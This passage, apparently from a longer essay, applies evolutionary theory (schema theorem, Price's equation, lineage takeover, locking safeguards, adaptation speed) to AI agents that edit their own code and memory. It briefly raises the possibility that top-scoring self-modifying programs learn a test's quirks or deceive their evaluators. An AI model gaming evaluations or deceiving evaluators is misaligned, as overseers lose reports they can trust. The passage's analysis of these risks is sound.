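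Holland also analyzed how a genetic algorithm affects the patterns within its strings. He called these patterns schemata. For example, in strings of ten binary digits, the schema 1?0???????, where a question mark stands for either digit, fits every string with a 1 in first place and a 0 in third. A cognitive schema, by contrast, is a working part such as a heuristic or skill. In a classifier system, a whole rule is a cognitive schema, while Holland's schemata are the patterns that the rule's string shares with other strings.

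His schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings will fit a pattern H in the next generation:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × [f(H, t) / f̄(t)] × [1 − p_c × d(H)/(L − 1) − p_m × o(H)].

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that fit the pattern H in generation t, and E means the expected value. f(H, t) is the average fitness of those strings, and f̄(t) is the average fitness of the whole population. L is the length of a string, and p_c is the chance that a chosen string is cut and joined to another. o(H) is the number of positions the pattern specifies, d(H) is the distance from the first of them to the last, and p_m is the chance that any one symbol changes.

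The first bracket describes selection. If strings with the pattern are 1.5 times as fit as average, they get 1.5 times the average number of offspring. The second bracket subtracts the losses from copying. A string of length L has L − 1 places to cut, and a cut can break the pattern only if it falls between the specified positions. Changing a symbol can break the pattern only at a specified position.

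For the pattern above, d(H) is 2 and o(H) is 2. With p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.01, the second bracket is about 0.82, so 20 matching strings should become at least 24 or 25. If an equally useful pattern had its two specified positions at opposite ends of the string, d(H) would be 9 and the minimum would drop to about 8. Short patterns survive this way of mixing strings better than long ones, regardless of how useful they are.

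The theorem covers one generation, and f(H, t) can change as the rest of the population changes, so the result can't simply be compounded over a hundred generations. The theorem also holds for any measure of fitness, even one that poorly matches what the designer wanted.

### Selection without copying

Brains may also work partly by selection. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Gerald Edelman argued that development produces a large and varied stock of neuron groups, and that experience then strengthens the connections of the groups whose activity proves useful. Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, had the immune system in mind, where the body makes many kinds of antibody-producing cell and an infection favours those that fit it.

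Francis Crick objected in 1989 that Gerald Edelman's theory of selection among neuron groups wasn't Darwinian, and suggested calling it "neural Edelmanism". An immune cell whose antibody fits an infection divides, and its daughters inherit the antibody, sometimes with small changes. A neuron group with stronger connections has more influence, but it doesn't produce more groups like itself.

The difference is easy to miss because the arithmetic can be identical. Let p_i be the share of influence that part i has, w_i its success, and w̄ the average success weighted by those shares. Then the rule

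new p_i = p_i × w_i / w̄

describes both a population in which successful types multiply and a fixed committee whose successful members get more votes. But a committee of ten can never do better than some combination of its original ten members. If the best member is copied with small changes, the system can try an eleventh option close to the best of the ten, then a twelfth close to the eleventh, and so reach solutions that nobody put there at the start.

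Chrisantha Fernando and Eörs Szathmáry responded to the objection by looking for ways a brain could make copies. With colleagues, they proposed that one group of neurons might copy another's pattern of connections or activity, with occasional errors, so that patterns of thought could evolve within seconds or minutes. Their computer models show that such copying is possible in principle, but researchers have not shown that it happens in real brains.

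Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that natural selection acting on the relationships between evolving parts can organise them much as learning organises a neural network. If they are right, biologists can use results from learning theory, but a network can learn without containing a population of evolving parts.

Crick's objection gives a test for whether competition among parts is evolution. A successful part must produce new parts that inherit what made it successful, and those copies must be able to differ. Eurisko met this condition when H12's record led to a variant of H12, but not when it lowered the energy gun's score. The case of H59 is unclear, because a high Worth could have led other heuristics to make variants of it, but Lenat reports only that its score rose. A classifier system evolves when its genetic algorithm runs, and between runs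 it only redistributes strength.

### Memories and skills in current agents

Many language-model agents now keep a store of lessons, past solutions or small programs. The agent can write an entry, retrieve it for a task, revise it or delete it, and each operation has a different evolutionary role.

Retrieving an entry lets it influence the agent but makes no lasting copy. Deletion is selection, but on its own it can only shrink the stock. Revision replaces an entry with a single successor, so on its own it involves no selection. The question for Continual Harness, the agent that refines its own skills and memory during a single run, is therefore whether useful entries multiply or only improve in place.

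Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, comes closer to evolution in one respect. It writes its skills as short programs and stores each one after another call to the language model judges that it has worked. To write a new skill, it retrieves a few old ones and shows them to the model as examples. The new program may borrow from any of them, so it can have several parents. It may also call an old skill, which uses that skill more without copying it. Voyager retrieves skills by how closely their descriptions match the task, so frequent success alone doesn't give a skill more descendants.

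Copying with variation can arise in an AI agent's memory without anyone trying to evolve anything. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues studied agents that store records of their past tasks and outputs. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. If the agent then saved the new output, the old record had in effect produced an altered copy of itself. Mistakes were copied in the same way and could accumulate.

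Xiong and colleagues also varied which records survived. Some versions stored only outputs that passed a quality check, and some deleted records that the agent had retrieved repeatedly with poor results. Combining both rules raised performance by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with storing everything. Under these rules, records vary, leave altered copies and survive according to their results, which is enough for evolution. How well this selection works depends on the quality check, since a lenient one lets bad records reproduce too. Unsafe habits can also spread from one task to the next this way.

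*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a failure of heredity. In one experiment, a language model rewrote an agent's entire memory after each task. When the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had reached without such a memory. The paper proposes keeping lessons as separate entries, counting how often each has helped or harmed, and making small local changes. This protects heredity. The counts work much like Eurisko's Worth scores, in that a helpful entry is more likely to stay, but nothing in the design gives it more offspring.

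These experiments mainly measure how well the agent does its tasks, and researchers can't tell from a rising score which entries caused the rise or how they spread. To find out, they could give every entry a permanent label, record which entries the agent had in view when it wrote each new one, and count each entry's descendants over several hundred tasks. They could then compare that count with how much the agent's score drops when they remove the entry. If the two correlated weakly, entries would be spreading for reasons other than their usefulness.

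### When a part spreads at the expense of the whole

Biology has many examples of that mismatch. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves to new places in the genome, and nearly half of the human genome comes from such elements, though most can no longer move. A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype, a variant of part of a chromosome, passes it to around 90 per cent of his offspring instead of the usual half, but mice with two copies often die as embryos or, if male, are sterile. Cancer is a faster version of the same conflict. A mutant cell that divides without restraint leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but when the cancer kills the body, those descendants usually die too.

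The same could happen in an agent's memory. Suppose a file holds 100 lessons, and one of them is so general ("check every step twice") that the agent retrieves it for almost every task. After each session, the agent rewrites the file. It replaces the general lesson, and each later variant of it, with two reworded versions, replaces every other lesson with one, and then deletes entries at random to keep the file at 100. The general lesson's variants would typically make up about 24 per cent of the file after five sessions and 91 per cent after ten. Meanwhile, the agent would lose the specialised lessons it needs for harder tasks. Its score might fall steadily, but the procedure doesn't use the score to decide which lessons to keep.

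Evolution has repeatedly reduced such conflicts through transitions, described by Watson and colleagues, in which units that once replicated independently came to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, for example, are copied together. Many animals begin life as a single cell, so their cells start out with nearly identical genes and have little to gain by competing. Animals also separate the cells that can produce offspring from the rest of the body, so a mutant skin cell cannot pass its genes to the next generation. Each arrangement suppresses differences in fitness among the parts, so selection acts mainly on differences between wholes.

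The Darwin Gödel Machine is similar because it copies an agent's code as a unit. One tool in the agent can't have more descendants than another, and both do well only if the agent does. The memory file could work the same way if the designer ran several agents, compared their scores and copied only whole files. A designer could also discard the notes an agent makes during a task and pass on only a tested core, which would act like the reproductive cells.

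When parts can reproduce only together, a good tool is lost if it arrives in the same agent as a bad one, and a useless tool spreads if its neighbours are good. Testing whole agents also takes far more work than scoring single entries. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, instead kept the parts separate and tried to reward each one for its own contribution. Its small programs bought control of the system from each other at auction, and money entered only as reward from outside. In the long run, a program that took more money than it helped to earn would not recover its costs from buyers. Hayek learned to solve block-stacking puzzles this way, but the value of a move in those puzzles is easy to score.

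It is unclear whether evolution would build such protections without a designer. Watson and colleagues describe the conventional view in biology that selection among parts can't produce a whole suited to a level of selection that doesn't yet exist. They hope to find exceptions, but note that binding parts together could also lock in harmful relationships. An engineer can impose the higher level by choosing what to copy, but the protection lasts only while the parts can't change the copying rule. This is why Lenat had to prevent Eurisko's heuristics from modifying some of its code.

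## Whether selection makes each generation better

Choosing the best variants doesn't guarantee that the next generation will be better than the last, because the chosen variants still have to produce good successors. In the coding example, three copies of an agent solved 38, 41 and 47 problems, an average of 42, and a script made the best copy the parent of the next three. Suppose the new copies, after their own edits, solve 44, 46 and 48. The average rises to 46, because choosing the best copy added five points and the edits then removed one.

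### Selection and transmission

The population geneticist George Price showed in 1970 that a change in the average of any trait splits into these two parts. His equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the trait, such as a test score, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A variant's relative fitness, w, is its number of successors divided by the average number. Δz is the average z of a variant's successors minus the variant's own z. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when variants with a high z tend to have a high w.

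Each parent counts w times in the next generation, and its successors average z + Δz, so the new average is E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives a change of E(wz) − z̄ + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − z̄ is the covariance of w and z.

In the example, the relative fitnesses are 0, 0 and 3, so E(wz) is 3 × 47 / 3 = 47 and the covariance is 47 − 42 = 5. Only the winner has successors, and they score one point lower than it did on average, so the other term is −1. If the edits had lowered scores by six points on average, the total would have been 5 − 6 = −1, and the new generation would have been worse than the old one even though the test was accurate and the script chose the best copy.

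*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls the two terms selection and transmission, and points out that they often oppose each other. A population can settle where they cancel out, with selection removing bad copies as quickly as reproduction creates them. The equation can't be used on its own to predict where that will be, since, as *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) notes, it separates the effect of selection from everything else but doesn't predict either. To forecast with it, an engineer would need to know beforehand how good the agent's edits will be.

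### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It follows from Price's equation when the trait is fitness itself and successors are exactly like their parents. Let W be a variant's number of successors and W̄ the average. With no mutation and an unchanging environment, the transmission term is zero, which leaves

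ΔW̄ = Cov(W/W̄, W) = Var(W) / W̄.

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. Suppose half of a population leaves one successor each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The fitter type makes up three quarters of the next generation, so the new average is indeed ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. The generation after that averages 2.8, and the increases get smaller as the average approaches 3.

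The population can't go beyond 3 without new variants. But new variants require successors that differ from their parents, which brings back the transmission term and removes the guarantee.

Fisher considered his theorem exact and general, which puzzled later biologists. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) explains that the theorem holds exactly for the total change in fitness only under very restricted assumptions, and biologists now usually read it as describing one part of that change. *The Price equation program* (2018) divides the variance in fitness into a part associated with inherited differences and a part due to circumstances that offspring don't inherit. Selection passes on only the inherited part. An AI agent's test score also depends partly on luck, since the same code may solve 45 problems on one run and 48 on another. If a script allots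 successors in proportion to score, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, only a quarter of the apparent gain reaches the next generation.

### How long a takeover takes

When a better variant does breed true, its spread is easy to calculate. Let p be its share of the population and s its advantage, so that it leaves 1 + s successors for every one that its rivals leave. Its odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by 1 + s in each generation:

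p_t / (1 − p_t) = [p_0 / (1 − p_0)] × (1 + s)^t.

A variant that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population starts with odds of 1 to 999. It reaches half the population when (1 + s)^t = 999, where s is its advantage per generation and t is the number of generations. With a 10 per cent advantage, that takes ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72 generations. With a twofold advantage (s = 1), it takes about 10. Starting from 1 in a million only doubles the time, to about 145 generations at the 10 per cent advantage. The variant is rare for most of the takeover, so someone who looks only at the most common version will notice it late.

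The formula leaves out chance. If the variant begins as a single copy and leaves 1.1 successors on average, with the number varying randomly (a Poisson distribution), it has about an 82 per cent chance of dying out before it becomes common. An engineer can prevent this loss by keeping every version.

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, observed takeovers among small neural networks. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its own architecture. Networks that recognised more digits had more offspring, and copying errors acted as mutations. In a population of 1,000 run for 6,000 generations, 24 mutations spread to every network. Those with a larger advantage tended to spread faster, as the formula predicts (the correlation between advantage and time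 taken to spread was −0.6). However, eight of the 24 didn't change the network's code and probably spread because they shared genomes with useful mutations. One mutation took over even though it was 1.2 per cent less fit than average when it appeared.

### When a fitter variant loses

The discussion so far has assumed that a fitter variant's offspring inherit its fitness. If mutation is heavy, a variant can have more successors than its rivals and still lose to them because its successors do badly. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". They picture all possible designs as a landscape in which height represents fitness. A design on a narrow peak may do very well, but most small changes make its offspring much less fit. Offspring of a design on a broad, lower peak remain about as fit as their parents.

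Harris (2026), whose main subject is AI systems that design their successors, gives a formula for this effect when fitness falls away from the peak in a bell curve and mutations are random and bell-shaped too. The long-run growth factor per generation of a population around the peak is

λ = f₀ × [s² / (s² + c)]^(d/2), where c = [σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²)] / 2.

Here f₀ is the height of the peak, s is now its width, σ is the typical size of a mutation in each direction, and d is the number of dimensions, meaning independent features of the design that can change. The quantity c measures how widely the population scatters around the peak when selection, which narrows the scatter, balances mutation, which widens it by σ².

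In ten dimensions, a population can grow faster on a low peak than on one ten times as high if the low peak is wider relative to the size of a typical mutation. Suppose the high peak has height 100 and σ²/s² is 1, so that a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. Then c is 1.62 times s², the bracket is 0.38, and its fifth power is 0.0081, so the population shrinks to about 0.8 of its size each generation. If the low peak has height 10 and σ²/s² is 0.01, it is ten times as wide as a typical mutation. The bracket is then 0.905, its fifth power is 0.61, and the population grows by a factor of about 6.1 each generation.

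With the same two peaks, the high one wins in five or fewer dimensions and the low one wins in six or more, because each extra dimension gives mutations another way to do damage.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001) confirmed the effect with small self-copying programs. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 cases, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

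It also happens in viruses. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of an animal virus. One contained the fittest individuals but also many very unfit ones, and a harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in it as in the other. This fragile population won under ordinary conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added enough of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical shifted the competition the same way.

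One of Shvartzman and Ram's networks is closer to a self-modifying AI. A mutation in generation 805 moved one of its layers from copying to recognising digits. Its accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but its copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per offspring, and the share of its offspring whose code would run fell from 99.9 to 6.3 per cent. Shvartzman and Ram multiply accuracy by that share to calculate fitness, which fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked the network above its parent. Still, one of its descendants had six further mutations that undid most of the damage, and three of those mutations later spread through the whole population.

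*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest", because robustness to mutation is part of fitness when mutation is common. That is right if fitness means leaving successors over many generations. An evaluator that scores one generation at a time does not measure this robustness, which is also why the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its whole lineage.

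### A one-way tree of designs

Harris's formula for peaks assumes that mutations are random, equally likely in every direction, and reversible. An AI that edits its own code chooses its changes, so Harris's main model replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs. The tree starts from a single founding program, and each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design. No branch leads back, and even an exact copy counts as a new point, one generation further down.

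Two ingredients determine what happens. The programs themselves set the design kernel, Q_mn, which is the probability that program n designs program m. People set the fitness function, f_n, which determines how much computing program n receives for producing successors. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

y_m(t+1) = Σ_n Q_mn f_n y_n(t).

A program's share of the population is its amount divided by the total. These shares can shift while the total supply of computing stays the same, so the amounts don't have to represent a growing number of computers.

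To compare lineages over the long run, Harris defines the lineage exponent

g_n = lim (s→∞) Z_n(s)^(1/s),

where Z_n(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. It is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, because it grows fourfold every two generations.

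The takeover criterion divides the population into two groups. If one group grows at a long-run rate b and the other at no more than a lower rate a, the slower group's share is eventually at most 1/(1 + (b/a)^t), which goes to zero. The earlier takeover calculation is a special case in which the advantage is the same in every generation. In the general case, the group with the higher long-run rate may trail for a long time before it takes over, because a and b describe only long-run growth.

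Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles, as when fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in stretches that get longer fast enough. Two such lineages could take turns nearly driving each other out. Equal exponents don't guarantee coexistence. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1 and one whose fitness is t/(t + 1) in generation t both have an exponent of 1, but the second one's share approaches zero.

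Harris also proves that a descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the best that any of its branches can do. When all the exponents exist, evolution is a process of elimination, and only lineages that match the founder's exponent can keep a lasting share.

For example, in a binary tree of programs, each program designs two successors with equal probability, one fitter and one less fit. The founding program has a fitness of 1, and the size of the change halves each generation, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛. The first two successors have fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Always following the fitter branch gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, getting closer to 2 without reaching it.

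A program t steps from the founder has an exponent of f_n + 2^(−t), which is the upper limit of what its descendants can reach. The exponent is 2 for the founder, 2 for its better successor and 1 for its worse one. The better successor's lineage makes up half the population in the first generation, then 75, 90 and 96 per cent in the next three. Within that lineage, the descendants of the better successor's own worse successor have an exponent of at most 1.5 and eventually die out too. In the long run, the only surviving line is the one that ran through the better successor at every step.

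Mean fitness rises in this tree because the average fitness of the two successors equals their parent's. The transmission term is therefore zero, and Fisher's theorem applies. The first generation has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the second has a mean of 1.25.

### What keeps fitness from falling

The general model doesn't require successors to be as fit as their parents on average, or even one successor to be as fit. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always half as fit, fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't stop the decline because there are no alternatives to choose from. Designing more successors doesn't help if all of them are less fit than their parents. Programs can't return to an earlier design, so a good design they abandon is lost unless a later one happens to match it.

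The first of two safeguards Harris considers is η-preservation, which requires at least a fraction η of every program's successors to be as fit as the program itself. A designer could arrange this by having each program propose itself as one of its successors. If the highest reachable fitness is f*, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least ηf*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 10, this guarantees only a factor of 1, because every copy of a good program still uses 90 per cent of its resources on other designs, which may all be bad. Mean fitness can also rise and fall indefinitely.

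The stronger safeguard, η-locking, requires at least a fraction η of every program's successors to be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only more locked copies. A program with a fitness of 10 then starts a line that grows tenfold in every generation after the first step, instead of a line that is guaranteed only to keep its size.

Under η-locking, mean fitness converges to f* if f* is finite. The proof uses the takeover criterion. For example, let f* be 10 and η be 0.1, and divide the population into two groups, locked copies with fitness above 9.5 and everything else.

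Because 10 is the limit, some reachable program has a fitness above 9.5, say 9.8. The number of its locked copies multiplies by 9.8 each generation.

The rest of the population can grow by a factor of at most 9.5. Members with a fitness of 9.5 or less each add at most 9.5 successors to the group. Any member with a higher fitness must be unlocked, so at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies that join the other group. Even with the maximum fitness of 10, it adds at most 9 to its own group.

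The locked group grows faster and takes over. The same argument works for a threshold of 9.9 or 9.99, so in the end nearly all programs have a fitness arbitrarily close to 10. There may be no program with a fitness of exactly 10, just as no program in the two-branch tree reaches 2.

The population fills up with programs that have stopped redesigning themselves. Those that still can redesign themselves can continue to find slightly better designs, but their share shrinks towards zero. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive similarly protects old versions, although its archived agents can still become parents.

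The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. A design counts as reachable even if its chance of being proposed is one in a billion, and because the equations treat the population as infinitely divisible, even that design gets a tiny share as soon as it is possible. A real run with a hundred variants could continue indefinitely without producing it. Also, f* is the best fitness that this founder's descendants can reach, and a different founder's descendants may be able to reach a much higher one.

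If fitness has no upper limit, locking no longer removes the failures. Harris describes a lineage that keeps finding designs so much fitter than all earlier ones that each new generation far outnumbers the locked copies. If most of the lineage's other successors are useless, a fraction of the population close to 1 − η (90 per cent in the example) can have zero fitness while mean fitness grows without limit. Harris leaves open whether the mean can also repeatedly fall back to low levels. This case matters more when fitness is something like money earned than when it is a test pass rate, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

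Whether a generation with higher fitness is also better for people depends on how fitness relates to usefulness. Let μ(f) be the average usefulness of programs with fitness f. If μ is bounded and changes smoothly, average usefulness converges on μ(f*) under η-locking. But μ may be highest at some lower fitness, for example if the top scores go to programs that have learned the test's quirks or, in an extension of Harris's model, to those that also deceive their evaluators. The average is also the wrong measure if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, even when almost all the others are good.

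### Which results survive contact between programs

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, merge their code, form coalitions or adapt to one another, and people never change the fitness function. Some results depend on these assumptions more than others.

Isolation matters most for the lineage exponents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists division of labour among specialised agents as a route to recursive self-improvement, alongside changes to a system's code and improvement through data. Suppose an agent that writes code solves 30 problems alone, one that finds bugs solves 5, and together they solve 60. A single number can't describe either agent's fitness, because it depends on whether the other is present. A similar problem arises if a program copies a tool from another lineage. Its descendants may do better than any its ancestor could have led to alone,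 so the ancestor's exponent no longer sets an upper limit.

Borrowing code seems less likely to undermine the convergence theorem. The proof requires that locked copies keep their fitness and that fitness has an upper limit, but it doesn't require each program to have only one parent. However, merging code could raise that limit by producing designs that neither lineage would have found alone.

Adaptation is a bigger problem for the 10-generation calculation, because a program's fitness then depends on what the others do. In a simple example, two types of agent earn computing time by solving problems others can't. If p is the share of type A, A's fitness is 2 − p and B's is 1 + p. Each type does better when it is rare, and the population settles at half of each. A has an advantage of nearly 100 per cent when it is very rare, but the calculation fails because this advantage disappears as A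 spreads, so A never takes over.

Locking a copy's code can't stop its fitness from falling if its rivals learn to beat that code. The convergence theorem therefore requires fitness to be independent of the rest of the population. Price's equation doesn't require this, and its transmission term includes the loss, since an exact copy can be less fit than its parent was if its rivals have since improved.

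People also change fitness when they replace a test, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does with its evaluators. After a single change, the theorem applies again, starting from the remaining programs, with a new f* under the new test. The locked copies help only if some of them do well on the new test. If the test changes every few generations, the population may never get close to any maximum, and a lineage's good score on the current test is weak evidence that it will be ahead on the next.

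## How much faster directed change is than blind mutation

When a test changes, a population that did well on the old one has to adapt, and how long this takes depends on where better variants come from. They may already exist and only need to spread, members may learn better behaviour and pass it on, or an agent may design new variants and test them. Lo and Zhao compare these three routes in a single model.

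The model is much simpler than a program that writes code. In each generation, every member of a large lineage chooses between two actions, a and b, before knowing which will succeed. Action a succeeds with probability p, and b succeeds the rest of the time. Members that chose the successful action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. All members inherit the same probability f of choosing a. Because the lineage is large, a fraction f of it chooses a, so it grows by a factor of mf when a succeeds and m(1 − f) when b does.

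If every member always chose the likelier action, the lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded. Long-run growth is highest when the share of the lineage choosing action a (f) equals the probability that a succeeds (p), so if a succeeds 60 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the lineage should choose it.

### The cost of outdated behaviour

Growth regret measures how much expected growth, on a logarithmic scale, a lineage loses in each generation because f differs from p:

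R_p(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures the loss from acting as if a succeeded with probability f when the true probability is p. It is zero only when f equals p.

Suppose p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but the lineage still behaves as if p were 0.4. Its regret is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081. A lineage with the right behaviour would typically grow about 8 per cent more per generation, and about 2.25 times as much over ten generations. If the first lineage moved halfway, to f = 0.5, its regret would fall to about a quarter, 0.020. Near the best behaviour, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so closing nine tenths of the gap removes about 99 per cent of the regret.

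Lo and Zhao measure speed in two ways. Adaptation time is the number of generations until regret falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value, and the adaptation rate is the exponential rate at which regret declines in the long run.

### Selection, learning and search

Their numerical example uses the same change from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one.

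Under the Darwinian mechanism, individuals don't change their behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better lineage spreads. Each success of *a* multiplies that lineage's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each success of *b* divides them by 1.5. Since *a* succeeds three times in five, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 every five generations on average. Growing from 1 in 10,000 to just over 90 per cent of the population, which removes 99 per cent of the regret, takes 29 of these net multiplications, or 145 generations. The better lineage is still a minority for about the first 115.

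The first theorem generalises this. Let Δ be the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, which is 0.081 here. The Darwinian adaptation rate is 2Δ, however rare the better lineage was at the start. But the adaptation time grows without limit, in proportion to ln(1/q₀)/Δ, as the better lineage's starting share, q₀, shrinks. If no lineage starts with the better behaviour, the population never adapts.

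The Lamarckian mechanism adds learning that offspring inherit, as when an agent passes its file of lessons to its successors. In each generation, the badly adapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. If λ is 0.1, 90 per cent of the gap remains after one generation, 81 per cent after two and about 10 per cent after 22. The second theorem gives an adaptation rate of −2 ln(1 − λ). For any chosen reduction in regret, it also sets a fixed limit on the expected time, however rare the better behaviour was at first, even if it was absent.

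Under the agent-directed mechanism, the badly adapted lineage also produces n variants of itself in each generation. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, anywhere from nothing up to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before. The gap changes according to

new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU*) × old gap,

where U* is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The third theorem shows that search adds 2G_n(ρ) to the Lamarckian adaptation rate, where G_n(ρ) is the average of −ln(1 − ρU*). As with learning alone, the expected time has a limit that doesn't depend on the starting share.

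Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and found these average times in generations:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The fourth theorem gives the conditions for this ranking. Inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection alone if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example. Agent-directed search is faster still because it adds to the rate of learning. Expected times follow the same order when the regret target is strict enough.

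Learning that is too slow can be worse than none. With λ = 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to remove 99 per cent of its regret, compared with 145 for selection alone. The badly adapted lineage improves enough to slow the spread of the better one, but not fast enough to catch up soon.

### How much of the speed comes from the assumptions

The ratio of 145 generations to 6.2 depends heavily on how rare the better behaviour was at the start. If 1 in 100 members had started with it, the Darwinian population would have needed only about 85 generations.

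The Darwinian population also has no mutation, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge, so its 145 generations measure how long an existing variant takes to spread. If no individual had the better behaviour, random mutation could supply it, but the population would first have to wait for the right mutation. The model gives no estimate of that wait.

More importantly, every variant in the agent-directed mechanism moves in the right direction. With only one variant per generation, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop in time from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that the agent's proposals help. Testing ten variants and keeping the best reduces the time further, to 3.9 generations.

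Now suppose a variant is equally likely to close up to half of the gap or widen it by up to half. With the other settings unchanged, producing one variant per generation would take roughly 17 generations, not much better than learning alone, while keeping the best of ten would take about 4. So when proposals are blind, most of the progress comes from selection, and an agent that usually proposes improvements needs much less selection.

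The model also has a fixed best behaviour, and regret can't fall below zero. The learning fraction, the reach of each variant and the number of variants stay constant, so agents that have adapted well don't become better at adapting. The theorems therefore describe how quickly a population approaches a known optimum, and don't show that improvement would accelerate. They also assume the evaluator has the right target, though another theorem covers the case where the target is wrong.

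### Why more variants help less and less

Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, an additional variant always increases the adaptation rate, but by less than the one before. In the most favourable case, a single variant can close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), and

G_n(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This sum grows roughly as ln n, so search adds about 2 ln n to the adaptation rate. With λ = 0.1, the rate is about 6.1 for ten variants and 15.2 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many variants makes adaptation about 2.5 times as fast.

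On harder problems, where ρ is less than 1, the gain has a ceiling of −2 ln(1 − ρ). Even the best variant can close at most a fraction ρ of the gap. When ρ is 0.5, an unlimited number of variants would give less than twice the adaptation rate of one variant.

If variants cost something, the best number is finite. Lo and Zhao set the cost of learning at 1 per generation and the cost of a variant at c, and minimise

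(1 + cn) / (adaptation rate with n variants).

With λ = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the number of variants that takes the least effort is nine when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, searching isn't worthwhile at all. It makes sense to search less on a harder problem because each attempt achieves less for the same effort. The best number also falls as c rises. At ρ = 0.5, it would be one if each variant took as much effort as a whole generation's learning (c = 1).

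The diminishing returns don't depend on this particular model. Suppose the effects of possible edits follow a normal distribution. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), a paper on comparing neural-network designs, gives the expected best of ten draws as about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best rises to about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws, about 3.2 for 1,000 and about 3.9 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less than the previous one because values quickly become rarer further from the mean.

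Suppose edits to a coding agent leave its score unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of two problems. The best of ten edits would gain about 3.1 problems, the best of 1,000 about 6.5 and the best of 10,000 about 7.7. Now suppose a better language model proposes edits that gain three problems on average, with the same spread. The best of ten would gain about 6.1, and the old source of edits would need around 500 tries to match it.

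*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that changing the mean shifts the expected maximum by the same amount. The better model therefore keeps its three-problem advantage however many edits both sources produce, and has it again in the next generation. Extra sampling can find a luckier edit, but it doesn't improve the source of the edits.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects of edits follow a bell curve. If most edits do nothing and a few are enormously valuable, a large search gains more than the bell curve implies. For one common kind of power-law distribution, the expected best of n draws grows roughly as the square root of n, so trying a hundred times as many edits would make the best one about ten times as good. Nobody has established which distribution edits to AI systems follow in general.

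### Better proposals in practice

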